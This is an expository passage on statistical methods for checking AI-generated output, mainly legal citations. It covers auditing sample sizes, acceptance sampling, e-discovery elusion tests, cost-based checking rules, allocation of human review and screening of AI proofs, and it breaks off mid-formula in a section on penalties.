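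*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a way to check a language model's claim without fixing the sample size in advance. The reviewer keeps a running score, which is multiplied by 1/*q* each time the claim passes a check, where *q* is the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check when a fallible human does the checking. The reviewer rejects the claim if it fails any check. If the reviewer accepts it only when the score reaches 1/δ, a false claim gets through with a probability of at most δ. For example, if the claim is that fewer than 1% of an archive's citations are wrong, and the reviewer detects 70% of wrong citations, *q* is 0.993. For a δ of 5%, the score has to reach 20, which takes 427 checks, the same as before. A reviewer who overestimates their own detection rate will set *q* too low and stop too early.

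### How auditors use these numbers

Auditors decide in advance how much error they will accept. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, defines the tolerable rate as the highest rate of deviations from a company's internal controls that an auditor would accept without relying less on those controls. In one example, the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 items has no deviations, which the PCAOB considers acceptable. This is consistent with the formula, because a sample of 60 would have no deviations only 4.6% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

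The PCAOB treats two or more deviations in the same sample as a sign that the risk may be too high. Two in 60 is a rate of 3.3%, but a sample of 60 would contain two deviations or fewer 42% of the time even if the true rate were 5%. The sample rate is the best single estimate, but the auditor still has to allow for the chance that the true rate is higher.

Some of the auditors' other rules also work well for citations. If auditors cannot examine a selected item, for instance because the paperwork is missing, and have no suitable alternative test, both standards require them to count it as a deviation. A reviewer who cannot find a cited case should likewise count it as wrong, at least provisionally, and not replace it with one that is easier to find. Fabricated cases are the hardest to find, so replacing them would remove the errors the sample is meant to detect. XRB also allows an auditor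 to dismiss an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work shows that it does not represent the rest. A lawyer who finds one invented case and deletes it without checking further has not shown that the other citations are sound.

Auditors can often use small samples because they have other evidence. PCAOB's appendix expresses this as a product of four risks:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × sampling test risk

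The overall risk of missing a serious error is the product of four probabilities: that the error arises, that the company's own controls miss it, that the auditor's other tests miss it, and that the sample misses it. Suppose an auditor wants an overall risk of 5%, assumes that a serious error is certain to arise, and expects the controls to miss it half the time and the other tests 30% of the time. The sample may then miss it 33% of the time (0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3)). At that risk, the auditor needs 22 clean items to rule out an error rate of 5%, instead of the 59 needed if the sample could miss it only 5% of the time. As with any second checker, each probability must refer to the errors that got past the earlier checks.

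The PCAOB also recognises nonsampling risk, which includes an auditor examining an error without recognising it. It states that good planning and supervision can reduce this risk to a negligible level. The detection rates in the previous section make that hard to believe for citation checking. For misrepresented cases, the reviewer's own misses could easily matter more than which citations happened to be sampled.

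### A low error rate is not a clean document

Checking a sample can't show that every citation is sound, which is the assurance a court wants. The Sixth Circuit, for example, expects a lawyer to verify every citation. A sample can support the claim that fewer than 1% of an archive's citations are wrong, but an archive of 100,000 could still contain almost 1,000 errors, and the sample wouldn't show where they all are. To be certain that a single brief contains no fabricated citations, someone has to check all of them.

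Auditing standards accept that sampling is not always enough. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm of a wrong conclusion. Where that comparison does not justify accepting any uncertainty, it says, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data". It also tells auditors to separate out the items for which no sampling risk is acceptable and examine every one. In a brief, those could easily be all the citations. The XRB adds that sampling is often inefficient for small populations.

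A sample can still give a reviewer a good reason to reject a document. Finding one invented case proves that the author did not check everything. In the divorce appeal in Georgia, 7 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's brief were to invented cases. A clerk who looked up five citations at random would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one invented case, and could then have sent the brief back without checking the other ten.

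The benefit of such a rule depends on how errors are spread across documents. Suppose one brief in ten contains three fabrications among its 60 citations and the other nine contain none. A reviewer checks ten random citations per brief and, after finding any fabrication, checks all the rest. That takes an average of 12 checks per brief, and 57% of the fabrications escape even if the reviewer recognizes every one they check. If the reviewer instead checked 12 random citations in every brief and corrected only the errors among them, 80% would escape. The rule catches more because the extra checks go to briefs where the reviewer has already found a fabrication.

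A suspected error may be a false alarm, however. If 1% of correct citations are wrongly flagged, a reviewer who rejects a brief over any flagged citation would reject almost one clean brief in ten after checking ten citations, and 45% after checking all 60. The reviewer should therefore confirm the error by hand before returning the brief, which takes minutes and is quicker than rechecking the whole document.

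### Acceptance sampling

Factories had the same problem with telephone parts, and engineers at the Bell System, the American telephone company, began developing inspection plans for it in the 1920s. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains plans that consist of two numbers, a sample size *n* and an allowable number of defects *c*. The inspector examines *n* items from a batch, called a lot. If no more than *c* are defective, the lot passes. Otherwise the inspector examines every remaining item and replaces the bad ones.

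A plan can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a bad lot, which Dodge and Romig call the consumer's risk, or fail a lot of normal quality, which they call the producer's risk. The operating characteristic curve shows both by giving the chance of passing for every possible share of defects. For a large lot this is the probability of drawing *c* defects or fewer:

chance of passing = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>, summed over *k* = 0 to *c*

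When *c* = 0, only the first term, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, remains. The table shows two of Dodge and Romig's plans for a lot of 1,000 items, both designed to pass a lot with 3% defects at most 10% of the time.

| Defective items in the lot | Chance of passing: 75 checked, none allowed | Chance of passing: 170 checked, two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 71% | 96% |
| 1% | 46% | 77% |
| 2% | 21% | 31% |
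| 3% | 9% | 9% |

The two plans protect equally well against bad lots, but at the factory's normal defect rate of 0.45%, the plan with the smaller sample fails 29% of lots. Each failure means inspecting the other 925 items, so this plan requires an average of 340 inspections per lot, compared with 205 for the other. A publisher that accepts a batch of AI-generated references only if a small sample has no errors may likewise spend most of its checking time on batches that were good enough.

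Dodge and Romig also calculated the highest average share of defects that could get through inspection. Good lots contain few defects, and bad lots mostly fail, after which the inspector checks every item and removes the defects. Under the plan with 170 items, the share that gets through therefore peaks at about 0.7%, when about 1.3% of incoming items are defective. This limit applies to the average over many lots, so any one lot may be worse. It also assumes that the inspector "never overlooks a defect". If the inspector catches only 70% of defects, the limit no longer holds. A lot with 10% defects would fail, but about 3% of its items would still be defective after the inspector had checked them all.

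Dodge and Romig wrote that sampling may not suit characteristics of vital importance when inspecting every item is feasible. It is vital to a court that a cited case exists, and checking whether all 60 cited cases exist is feasible. A database of a million AI-written product descriptions is much more like the telephone parts, because a few mistakes in it do little harm.

### The elusion test

Courts do accept samples in discovery, the process in American lawsuits by which each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. The archives can contain millions of emails, so lawyers use keywords or software to pick out those likely to be relevant and set the rest aside. The documents set aside are called the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is called elusion. An elusion test estimates that share from a random sample of the null set.

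In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over drug prices, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether a company that searched by keyword must run such a test. The company objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it. The court sided with the plaintiffs, who had asked for a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. For a very large null set, the usual formula gives

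*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401 documents.

The court reasoned that a keyword search will miss some relevant documents, and that a sample can show how many. It also held that disclosure "need not be perfect" as long as it results from a reasonable inquiry. That explains why judges accept sampling for disclosure but not for citations. If a search misses one email in a million, the other side still receives most of the evidence, but a lawyer who cites an invented case has told the court something false.

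Elusion is easy to misread. The Rockford order quotes a commentator who considered a search reasonable because less than 5% of the discarded documents in the samples were potentially relevant. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many relevant documents the search did find:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + elusion × size of the null set)

Suppose the null set contains a million documents and the elusion rate is 1%, so the search missed 10,000 relevant documents. If it found 90,000, its recall is 90%. If it found 10,000, its recall is only 50%, although the elusion rate is the same. At 5% elusion, a search that found 10,000 would have a recall of only 17%.

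Who judges the sample also matters. Lawyers who define relevance too narrowly will discard relevant documents, then find nothing wrong when they check the discarded pile. The Federal Trade Commission suspected something like this of Uber. Uber's lawyers were training review software with their own decisions and had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), the judge ordered Uber in July to hand over 300 random documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant, so that the FTC could test the decisions itself. If the FTC disagreed with none of the 300 decisions, the rule of three would put the share of documents wrongly discarded, by the FTC's standard, below about 1%.

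Courts disagree about when a party can demand such tests. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) quotes a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who said on 10 July that courts routinely require some form of validation because otherwise "discovery would be a black box". On 1 July, a California court had refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool that was making the final decisions on relevance. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs first had to identify a specific deficiency, and that the size of the collection, about 204,000 documents, did not count as one.

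Toal and colleagues, lawyers at Paul, Weiss, find this reassuring for companies that adopt AI review. The requirement protects companies from speculative requests, but it's hard to meet because the elusion test is the most direct way to find out whether relevant documents are missing. LinkedIn had people review samples of the tool's decisions, so there may be estimates that the other side cannot see. Parties can avoid the dispute by agreeing in advance on what to share. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, both sides agreed to share their prompts and elusion rates, according to Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026).

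An elusion test also cannot detect anything outside the set of documents it samples. In the Washington case, the plaintiffs later asked for samples from three groups: the documents coded as irrelevant (the null set), those coded as relevant, and those excluded before the review began. EDRM's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on testing the null set and that the court refused the wider request in August. The same limit applies in auditing, where PCAOB points out that sampling the items recorded in an account cannot reveal the items that someone left out. Likewise, a perfect check of all 60 citations in a brief would not reveal that the lawyer had omitted a decision that goes against the client.

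### Clustered errors

The formulas assume that the reviewer draws each item separately from the whole population. Reviewers may be tempted to check a few whole documents instead, which can make the sample unreliable. Suppose an archive holds 100 briefs with 60 citations each, and 1% of the citations are wrong. All 60 errors are in five briefs, with 12 in each. The reviewer has time to check 300 citations and always recognises an error.

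| How the reviewer spends 300 checks | Chance of finding no error |
|---|---|
| All 60 citations in five random briefs | 77% |
| 300 random citations from the whole archive | 5% |
| Three random citations from every brief | 3% |

Five whole briefs are a poor sample because the citations in one brief resemble each other. If the first 20 citations in a brief are sound, checking the other 40 adds little information about the archive. The reviewer checks 300 citations but has a sample of only five for estimating the share of bad briefs. In a large archive, five clean briefs rule out only that more than 45% of briefs contain errors. XRB likewise warns auditors that blocks of neighbouring items are rarely an appropriate sample.

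In practice, errors can be concentrated in a few documents, so a small sample of documents can miss most of them. A reader who picked five of the 50 papers in İlter's second audit at random would have had an 81% chance of missing the two that contained most of the fabrications. Spreading the checks over many documents avoids this problem but is somewhat less efficient, because the reviewer has to get to know each document before judging whether its sources support its claims.

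### Predictable samples

An author who knows which items the reviewer will check can make the sample worthless. Suppose a law partner always checks the first ten citations in a brief, and an associate who has noticed this makes sure those ten are right and neglects the other 50. If the brief contains three fabrications, the partner's chance of finding at least one falls from 43% to zero. The partner can't calculate this drop from the result, because all she sees is ten clean citations.

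A sample can mislead even when no one is dishonest. XRB tells auditors who don't select items randomly to avoid predictable habits, such as always choosing or avoiding the first or last entries on a page, or skipping items that are hard to locate. A reviewer who prefers famous cases because they are quick to look up has a similar habit, and never checks the obscure ones, where an invented citation is less conspicuous.

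Random selection removes the author's advantage. If the reviewer draws ten of 60 citations at random, a single fabrication has a one-in-six chance of being among them wherever the author puts it. The reviewer should draw the sample only after receiving the final version, so that the author can't change the document after learning which citations were drawn. The order against Uber largely met this condition, because it sampled decisions that reviewers had made before any court ordered a sample of them. Uber wanted the 300 documents to come from the software's output, but the judge chose the initial set that the reviewers had used to train it, for speed and because the FTC wanted to see the earliest decisions.

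## How should a reviewer divide limited checking time?

Sometimes the best plan is to check nothing. Suppose each check costs $10 and each missed error costs $1,000. If 0.5% of items are wrong, leaving an item unchecked costs $5 on average, less than the check. If 2% are wrong, it costs $20, so checking is worthwhile. The two costs are equal when 1% of items are wrong.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work with Japanese manufacturers, based a rule for factories on this comparison. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls it the all-or-none rule: if a supplier's error rate is stable, the factory should inspect either every part or none. Deming assumed that inspectors miss nothing, but the rule also works with a detection rate. If a reviewer checks *n* of *N* items,

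expected cost = *N* × *p* × *L* + *n* × (*c* − *p* × *d* × *L*),

where *p* is the error rate, *L* the loss from one escaped error, *c* the cost of one check and *d* the detection rate. The first term is the loss if nobody checks anything. Each check then adds its own cost and removes an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*. Because every check changes the total by the same amount, the total is lowest at one of the two extremes. Checking everything is cheaper when

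*p* > *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*).

If a check catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Liu and colleagues measured a 6.57% error rate for GPT-5.1, which is far above this threshold. At that rate, checking none of the 60 citations in the brief would cost an expected $3,942, while checking all of them would cost $1,388 ($600 for the checks and $788 for the errors they miss). The 0.14% fabrication rate in İlter's survey papers is far below the threshold. An unchecked reference there costs $1.40 on average, so a $10 check isn't worthwhile.

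SPC for Excel retells two of Deming's examples. A television manufacturer paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all. Each television contained 60 circuits, so the company wasted almost $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so the store should have checked every one.

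Deming also assumed that the factory tests every finished product, so a bad part is always found and costs a known amount to repair. A brief has no such test. An invented case may never be noticed, or it may lead to a dismissal, so *L* has to be an average over all the possible outcomes. Even in factories, *L* is uncertain. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, points out that damage to the company's reputation is the largest part of it. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, warns that the same analyst can get completely different results by including slightly different costs. He expects analysts who lack data to overestimate the loss, which would make them inspect everything.

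A reviewer can often avoid this problem by asking how large the loss would have to be to justify checking. Checking is worthwhile if *L* is greater than *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*). At GPT-5.1's error rate and 80% detection, that threshold is $190. Almost any lawyer would expect a fabricated citation to cost more than that, so the reviewer doesn't need an exact estimate of the loss. For İlter's survey papers, the threshold is about $8,900, and editors could reasonably disagree about whether one bad reference does that much harm.

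### When a sample is worth its cost

The all-or-none rule is not always right, and Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, explains why factories use acceptance sampling. A manufacturer whose process is stable and good enough should accept every batch without inspection. But sooner or later something goes wrong, and the process turns out much worse batches until somebody notices. Sampling protects against these batches, but it requires inspecting part of every batch and leads to rejecting some normal ones. Hald also thought that error rates usually vary between batches even when nothing has gone wrong, in which case sampling helps to sort acceptable batches from unacceptable ones.

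AI output is more like Hald's variable process than Deming's stable one. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a later version of ChatGPT had more than five times the error rate of an earlier one. Stability is unusual in factories too. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, calls it an achievement that takes determined effort, and argues that a manufacturer without it cannot rationally predict quality or cost.

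Suppose a publisher has an archive of 10,000 AI-generated references, all written by one of two models, but doesn't know which. One model gets 0.2% of references wrong and the other gets 5% wrong, and the publisher thinks either model is equally likely to have written the archive. Checking a reference costs $10 and has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one. Each error that escapes costs $1,000.

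| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Check nothing | $260,000 |
| Check everything | $152,000 |
| Check 200 at random, then check the rest only if at least two are wrong | $113,000 |
| Learn for free which model it was, then follow the all-or-none rule | $110,000 |

The sample costs $2,000 and saves the publisher about $39,000, because it almost always identifies the model.

Some critics of sampling rely on a theorem Alexander Mood published in 1943, which implies that the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch. Puntel fairly objects that the theorem would also rule out control charts, which track small samples over time and which the critics recommend instead. The theorem holds when every item has the same fixed chance of being wrong and the inspector already knows that chance. The publisher doesn't know the chance that a reference is wrong, and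 learns about the unchecked references by finding out which model wrote them.

A reviewer who has decided not to check still needs to find out when the error rate changes. SPC for Excel says that "no inspection" includes enough checks to confirm that the supplier's process is stable, and Puntel recommends re-estimating *p* at intervals. Baudin's blog describes a factory that has received a million parts, three of them defective. Testing 260 parts from a new delivery of 1,000 raises the chance that no defective part reaches production from 99.6% to only 99.7%. But a single defect in the delivery would be strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed, and a good reason to inspect everything for a while. For AI output, a new model version is an obvious time to take a new sample.

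### Ranking unequal items

The all-or-none rule treats all items alike, but the citations in a brief differ. Some are more likely to be wrong, some would do more damage, and some take longer to check. Checking an item avoids an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so the loss avoided per minute or per dollar is

priority = *p* × *d* × *L* ÷ *c*,

with each quantity estimated separately for each item. A reviewer with limited time should start with the highest priority and work down. If the reviewer skipped an item and checked one with a lower priority instead, moving that time to the skipped item would reduce the expected loss. The only complication is at the end of the list, where the next item may not fit into the remaining time.

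If costs are measured in dollars, the reviewer should stop when the priority falls below 1, even if there is time left. For identical items, this is the same as the all-or-none rule.

Reviewers can easily forget to consider how likely they are to catch an error if they check for it. A reviewer who cannot follow a technical patent decision may suspect that a brief misrepresents it, but would gain little by reading the decision. Checking that citation is therefore a low priority for this reviewer, though it would be a high priority for a colleague who knows patent law.

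Auditors apply similar reasoning to money. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an edition of the international auditing standard, describes two methods, and IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022) still has an appendix on both. The first is stratification, in which the auditor divides the items into groups and samples each group separately. Auditors often group items by monetary value, since 20% of the items may account for 90% of the total. They can also group by risk, for example by sorting unpaid bills by age to estimate how many customers will fail to pay. The results for one group apply only to that group, so finding no errors in a sample of large invoices is no evidence about the small ones.

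*A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) groups claims by dollar amount, samples from most groups, and audits every extremely large claim. The PCAOB similarly wants auditors to individually examine any item that could by itself contain more error than is tolerable in the whole account.

The second method is value-weighted selection, in which the auditor draws individual dollars at random and examines the invoices they belong to. Suppose 100 invoices total $100,000, and one of them is for $20,000. If the auditor draws ten invoices at random, the large one has a 10% chance of being selected. If the auditor draws ten random dollars instead, its chance is 89% (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>).

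When choosing which citations to check, a reviewer can weight each one by the most harm an error in it could do. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an election audit that used a comparable method. Each batch of ballots had a chance of being drawn proportional to the largest counting error it could contain.

### When losses do not add up

The priority formula assumes that two escaped errors do twice as much harm as one. Some penalties work this way, such as the fine in *Couvrette*, which rose with each invented case or quotation. But often a single fabrication causes most of the harm, because the judge stops trusting the lawyer or the client finds another lawyer. In those cases, the reviewer needs to know the chance that at least one fabrication remains. The table shows this chance for a brief with 60 citations, each with an independent 6% chance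 of being fabricated, assuming the reviewer catches every fabrication among the citations they check.

| Citations checked | Chance that at least one fabrication remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 55 | 27% |
| 60 | 0% |

The first 30 checks, half the work, remove only 13 percentage points of the risk, while the last ten remove 46. If fabrications cost the same $5,000 however many there are, the first 30 checks save an average of $22 each and the last ten save about $230 each.

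When the value of one check depends on the others, the reviewer should compare whole plans, and should usually finish one kind of check for the entire document before starting another. Checking all 60 citations in the brief costs $600 and saves almost $4,900. The first check alone costs $10 and saves only $8, because there are probably several other fabrications in the brief. A reviewer who considered one check at a time could therefore wrongly decide not to check any citations.

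Imperfect detection also matters more in this case. A reviewer who checks everything and notices 95% of fabrications still has about a one in six chance of missing at least one.

### A six-hour budget

Suppose a lawyer has six hours to check the brief. It has 60 citations, of which 20 include quotations and nine are central to the argument. The first error rate below is close to that of GPT-5.1. The other error rates and the losses are assumptions.

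| Check | Number | Minutes each | Chance of an error | Detection rate | Loss if the error escapes | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 60 | 2 | 6% | 95% | $5,000 | $143 |
| Is the quotation accurate? | 20 | 5 | 5% | 90% | $2,000 | $18 |
| Does a central case support the claim? | 9 | 15 | 3% | 80% | $10,000 | $16 |
| Does a routine case support the claim? | 51 | 15 | 3% | 80% | $2,000 | $3 |

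The lawyer works down the table. The 60 existence checks take two hours, the 20 quotation checks take an hour and 40 minutes, and reading the nine central cases takes two hours and 15 minutes. That leaves five minutes, which is too little to read another case.

Before any checking, the brief is expected to contain 6.4 errors: 3.6 fabricated citations, one wrong quotation and 1.8 misrepresented cases. After six hours about 1.9 remain, an escape rate of 29%. About 1.5 of these are misrepresented cases among the 51 citations the lawyer has not read, with a 79% chance of at least one. Six hours of full checks on randomly chosen citations would have covered only 19 of them, and just over 70% of the errors would have escaped.

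The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change | Effect on the plan | Misrepresented cases left unread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 readings | 1.5 |
| Software confirms in seconds that the cases exist | 17 readings | 1.3 |
| Only 0.5% of quotations are wrong | No quotation checks, 16 readings | 1.3 |
| Reading a case takes 6 minutes | 23 readings | 1.1 |
| 10% of citations misrepresent the case | Central readings come before quotations, but the same checks fit | 5.1 |

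The plan depends little on the exact error rates. The quotation checks are worth doing if at least 0.9% of quotations are wrong, and the existence checks if at least about 0.13% of cases are invented. The number of errors that remain is much more sensitive to these rates. If misrepresented cases are three times as common as the lawyer thinks, the lawyer would do the same checks and miss three times as many of these errors. Automating the existence checks frees two hours, but reading is so slow that using this time for it removes only about a quarter of an error.

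Reading the other 51 cases would take another 12 hours and 45 minutes. If the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, each 15-minute reading costs $75 and avoids an expected loss of only $48. By the priority rule, the lawyer should stop after six hours. But stopping then would not satisfy the Sixth Circuit, and the $48 leaves out losses that fall on the opponent and the court. A lawyer who wants to check every citation fully in six hours would have to cut the brief to about 19 citations.

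### Learning where the errors are

The priority rule needs an error rate for each group of items, which a reviewer usually has to guess. An organisation that checks AI output every day can estimate the rates from those checks as it goes. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a limited number of human judgments, or labels, among many tasks without knowing in advance where the AI is unreliable.

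Their method builds on prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of AI labels. Suppose software marks 8% of 10,000 citations as misrepresented, and a person checks a random 200 of them. Among the 200, the software marks 9%, but the person finds that only 5% are really misrepresented. The software overstates the rate by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 4%. In the version that Ye and colleagues use,

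estimate = λ × AI average for all items + average of (human label − λ × AI label) for the checked items.

The example uses λ = 1. λ should be smaller when the AI system is less reliable, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels.

How many labels a task needs depends on how much the human labels still vary after this correction. Ye and colleagues call this variance the task's difficulty, *A*. With *n* labels, the expected squared error of the estimate is roughly *A* ÷ *n*. If task *i* has importance *w* and each label costs *c*, the total error for a given budget is lowest when

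number of labels for task *i* ∝ √(*w* × *A* ÷ *c*).

This is a version of a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The number of labels grows with the square root of a task's difficulty, so a task four times as difficult gets only twice as many, because each additional label for the same task helps less than the one before. The priority rule has no square root, since looking up the tenth citation can uncover an error just as well as looking up the first. Neyman's rule is therefore right for estimating error rates, and the priority rule for removing errors.

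Because the tasks' difficulties are unknown at first, the method updates its estimates of them after every label. It gives the next label to the task where that label could plausibly reduce the error most for its cost. This favors tasks with few labels so far, because their difficulty is less certain. In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the method's allocation was 3.4% worse than the ideal one by the researchers' measure, compared with 36.4% for equal allocation. It matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels.

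The gain was much smaller on real data. Ye and colleagues used a survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, in which a language model had predicted each person's answers from their profile. The method saved at most 4.5% of the labels compared with equal allocation, although the hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest. Much of the reason is that the best number of labels grows with the square root of difficulty, so a question ten times as difficult justifies only about three times as many labels. By a rough calculation from the spread of difficulties, knowing every difficulty in advance would have saved only about a tenth of the labels if the questions were equally important.

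Larger gains require tasks that differ in several ways at once. In artificial scenarios based on the survey, the method's error was up to 18% lower than with equal allocation when tasks differed strongly in importance, checking time or difficulty, and up to 40% lower when they differed in all three. Citation checking may involve tasks this varied, because looking up a case takes two minutes and reading one takes 15. If an organisation's tasks are fairly similar, equal allocation is simpler and nearly as good.

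*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing the tests that developers use to compare AI models, also assigns more checks to groups that are large or variable. But it requires the auditor to use a pilot sample to set the number of checks for each group before seeing the final results. Ye and colleagues consider separate pilots costly and unreliable, because a system's error rate may change with the prompt or the model. An auditor who wants to publish an error rate with a guaranteed margin still needs to set the numbers in advance, because *CleanScore*'s formula for the margin assumes fixed sample sizes. A company that only wants to improve its own checking can adjust the numbers as results come in.

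### Screening before experts look

Expert time is especially scarce in mathematics, where AI systems can produce many long proofs and most attempts at a hard problem fail. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that tries to remove invalid solutions before an expert sees them. Rejecting a valid solution could mean losing a discovery, so the researchers first limit the share of valid solutions the system may reject, for example to 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

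OSVerify separates finding a possible error from judging it:

1. An AI model splits the solution in two, splits the parts again, and looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in every part.
2. A validator, also an AI model, examines each proposed error several times and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. The system rejects the solution if the validator judges any one error to be serious often enough.

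The second step, separating serious errors from harmless ones, is easier than judging whether a whole solution is valid. On a set of research-level problems, the same model scored 0.90 on the second step and 0.68 on judging whole solutions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The benefit to experts depends on how rare valid solutions are:

solutions reviewed per valid one found = 1 + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*v* × (1 − *f*)),

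where *v* is the share of solutions that are valid, *r* is the share of invalid solutions that the system rejects, and *f* is the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The next table applies the formula to results from Putnam100, a set of competition problems, with *f* at 5%. It assumes that one solution in 20 is valid.

| Screening | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions reviewed per valid one |
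|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Repeated votes by one model | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 3.1 |

Across the benchmarks, OSVerify left experts with an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the validator. On the research-level problems, the reductions were smaller, at 34% and 41%. Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one. As part of a larger AI system, OSVerify helped settle three open conjectures in a field related to the Langlands program, and experts have confirmed the proofs.

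The researchers set the rejection threshold on problems with known solutions. To get the same savings on new problems, a user would have to estimate the threshold, which the researchers suggest doing from a small sample or from similar problems. Allowing no wrongful rejections can also remove the benefit. Under that setting, the untrained version rejected nothing on Putnam100 with one of the two models they tested.

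The threshold may need to change over time. If only 1% of solutions were valid instead of 5%, experts using the untrained version would have to review about 32 solutions for each valid one instead of seven. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) reach a related conclusion in *NOVA* about AI systems that learn from their own accepted results. Once a system has made the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer, and it can accept more false results than true ones even at an error rate that used to be harmless.

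A lawyer who uses software to decide which citations to leave unread would need the opposite limit, one on the share of wrong citations that the software accepts, and would have to put up with more false alarms. Experts still review everything that OSVerify accepts, so an invalid solution that gets through the screen takes up only some of their time. Nobody looks again at the citations that the lawyer's software accepts.

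### Why some checks should stay random

The lawyer in the six-hour example ranked the 51 routine citations last, assuming that only 3% of them misrepresent the case. If the true rate were 10%, reading each one would cost $75 and avoid an expected loss of $160, so the lawyer should read them all. But a lawyer who always follows the ranking never reads a routine citation, and so never learns the true rate. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) argues more generally that an inspector searching for one rare item should give anything that could be that item some chance of inspection.

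Keeping some checks random costs little. Suppose the lawyer spends an extra half-hour per brief reading two randomly chosen routine citations. At the assumed rate of 3%, the two readings cost $150 and avoid an expected loss of $96, for a net cost of $54 per brief. After 50 briefs, the lawyer has read 100 routine citations. With 80% detection, the lawyer should have found two or three misrepresented cases if the rate is 3%, and about eight if it is 10%. At 10%, reading all the routine citations would save about $4,300 per brief, which is more than the $2,700 net cost of the random checks over all 50 briefs at the 3% rate.

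To estimate the overall error rate, a reviewer must keep the random checks separate from the targeted ones. Suppose a lawyer reads all nine central cases in a brief and finds two errors, then reads a random ten of the 51 routine cases and finds one. Each routine case in the sample represents 5.1 routine cases, so the estimate for the whole brief is 2 + 5.1, or about seven errors. Pooling the 19 readings would give about 9.5, because the central cases, which had a higher error rate, are overrepresented among them. Jarmak describes the same correction for tests that deliberately include more defects than occur in practice.

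An error in a group that seemed safe should also change what the reviewer checks next. The FRC's standard suggests looking for a feature the errors share, such as a type of transaction, a location or a period, and examining every item with that feature. If a random check shows that the AI system misrepresented a case it had described from a summary instead of the opinion, the lawyer should read every other case the system described that way.

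## Do penalties make people check?

The break-even rules in the previous section assume that whoever pays for a check also bears the loss from a missed error. In court, the filer pays for the check, but the opponent and the judge bear much of the loss. In *Williams v. Honl*, a decision of the Oregon Court of Appeals, Lagesen (2026) quotes a federal judge in Mississippi who called this the "creation-response imbalance", because one side can create a fake brief with a click and everyone else must work out which parts are true. The opening brief in *Williams* cited nine cases, six of them for nonexistent quotations or for propositions they did not plausibly support. The opponent's lawyer and an assistant spent about 23 hours responding, mostly on an answering brief that they would then have to replace. The court ordered the filer's lawyers to pay the resulting fees of $8,044.25.

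Suppose checking whether all 60 citations in the example brief exist costs $600, and each citation has a 1% chance of being fabricated. An unchecked brief then has a 45% chance of containing a fabrication (1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>). Checking is worthwhile overall if a brief with a fabrication costs other people more than about $1,300, which is less than four hours' work at the rates in *Williams*. But the filer has little reason to spend the $600 unless a penalty makes them bear some of those costs.

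### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker argued in a 1968 essay, *Crime and Punishment*, that people compare what they gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A filer who cares only about money will therefore check the brief when

cost of checking < *b* × *q* × *F*,

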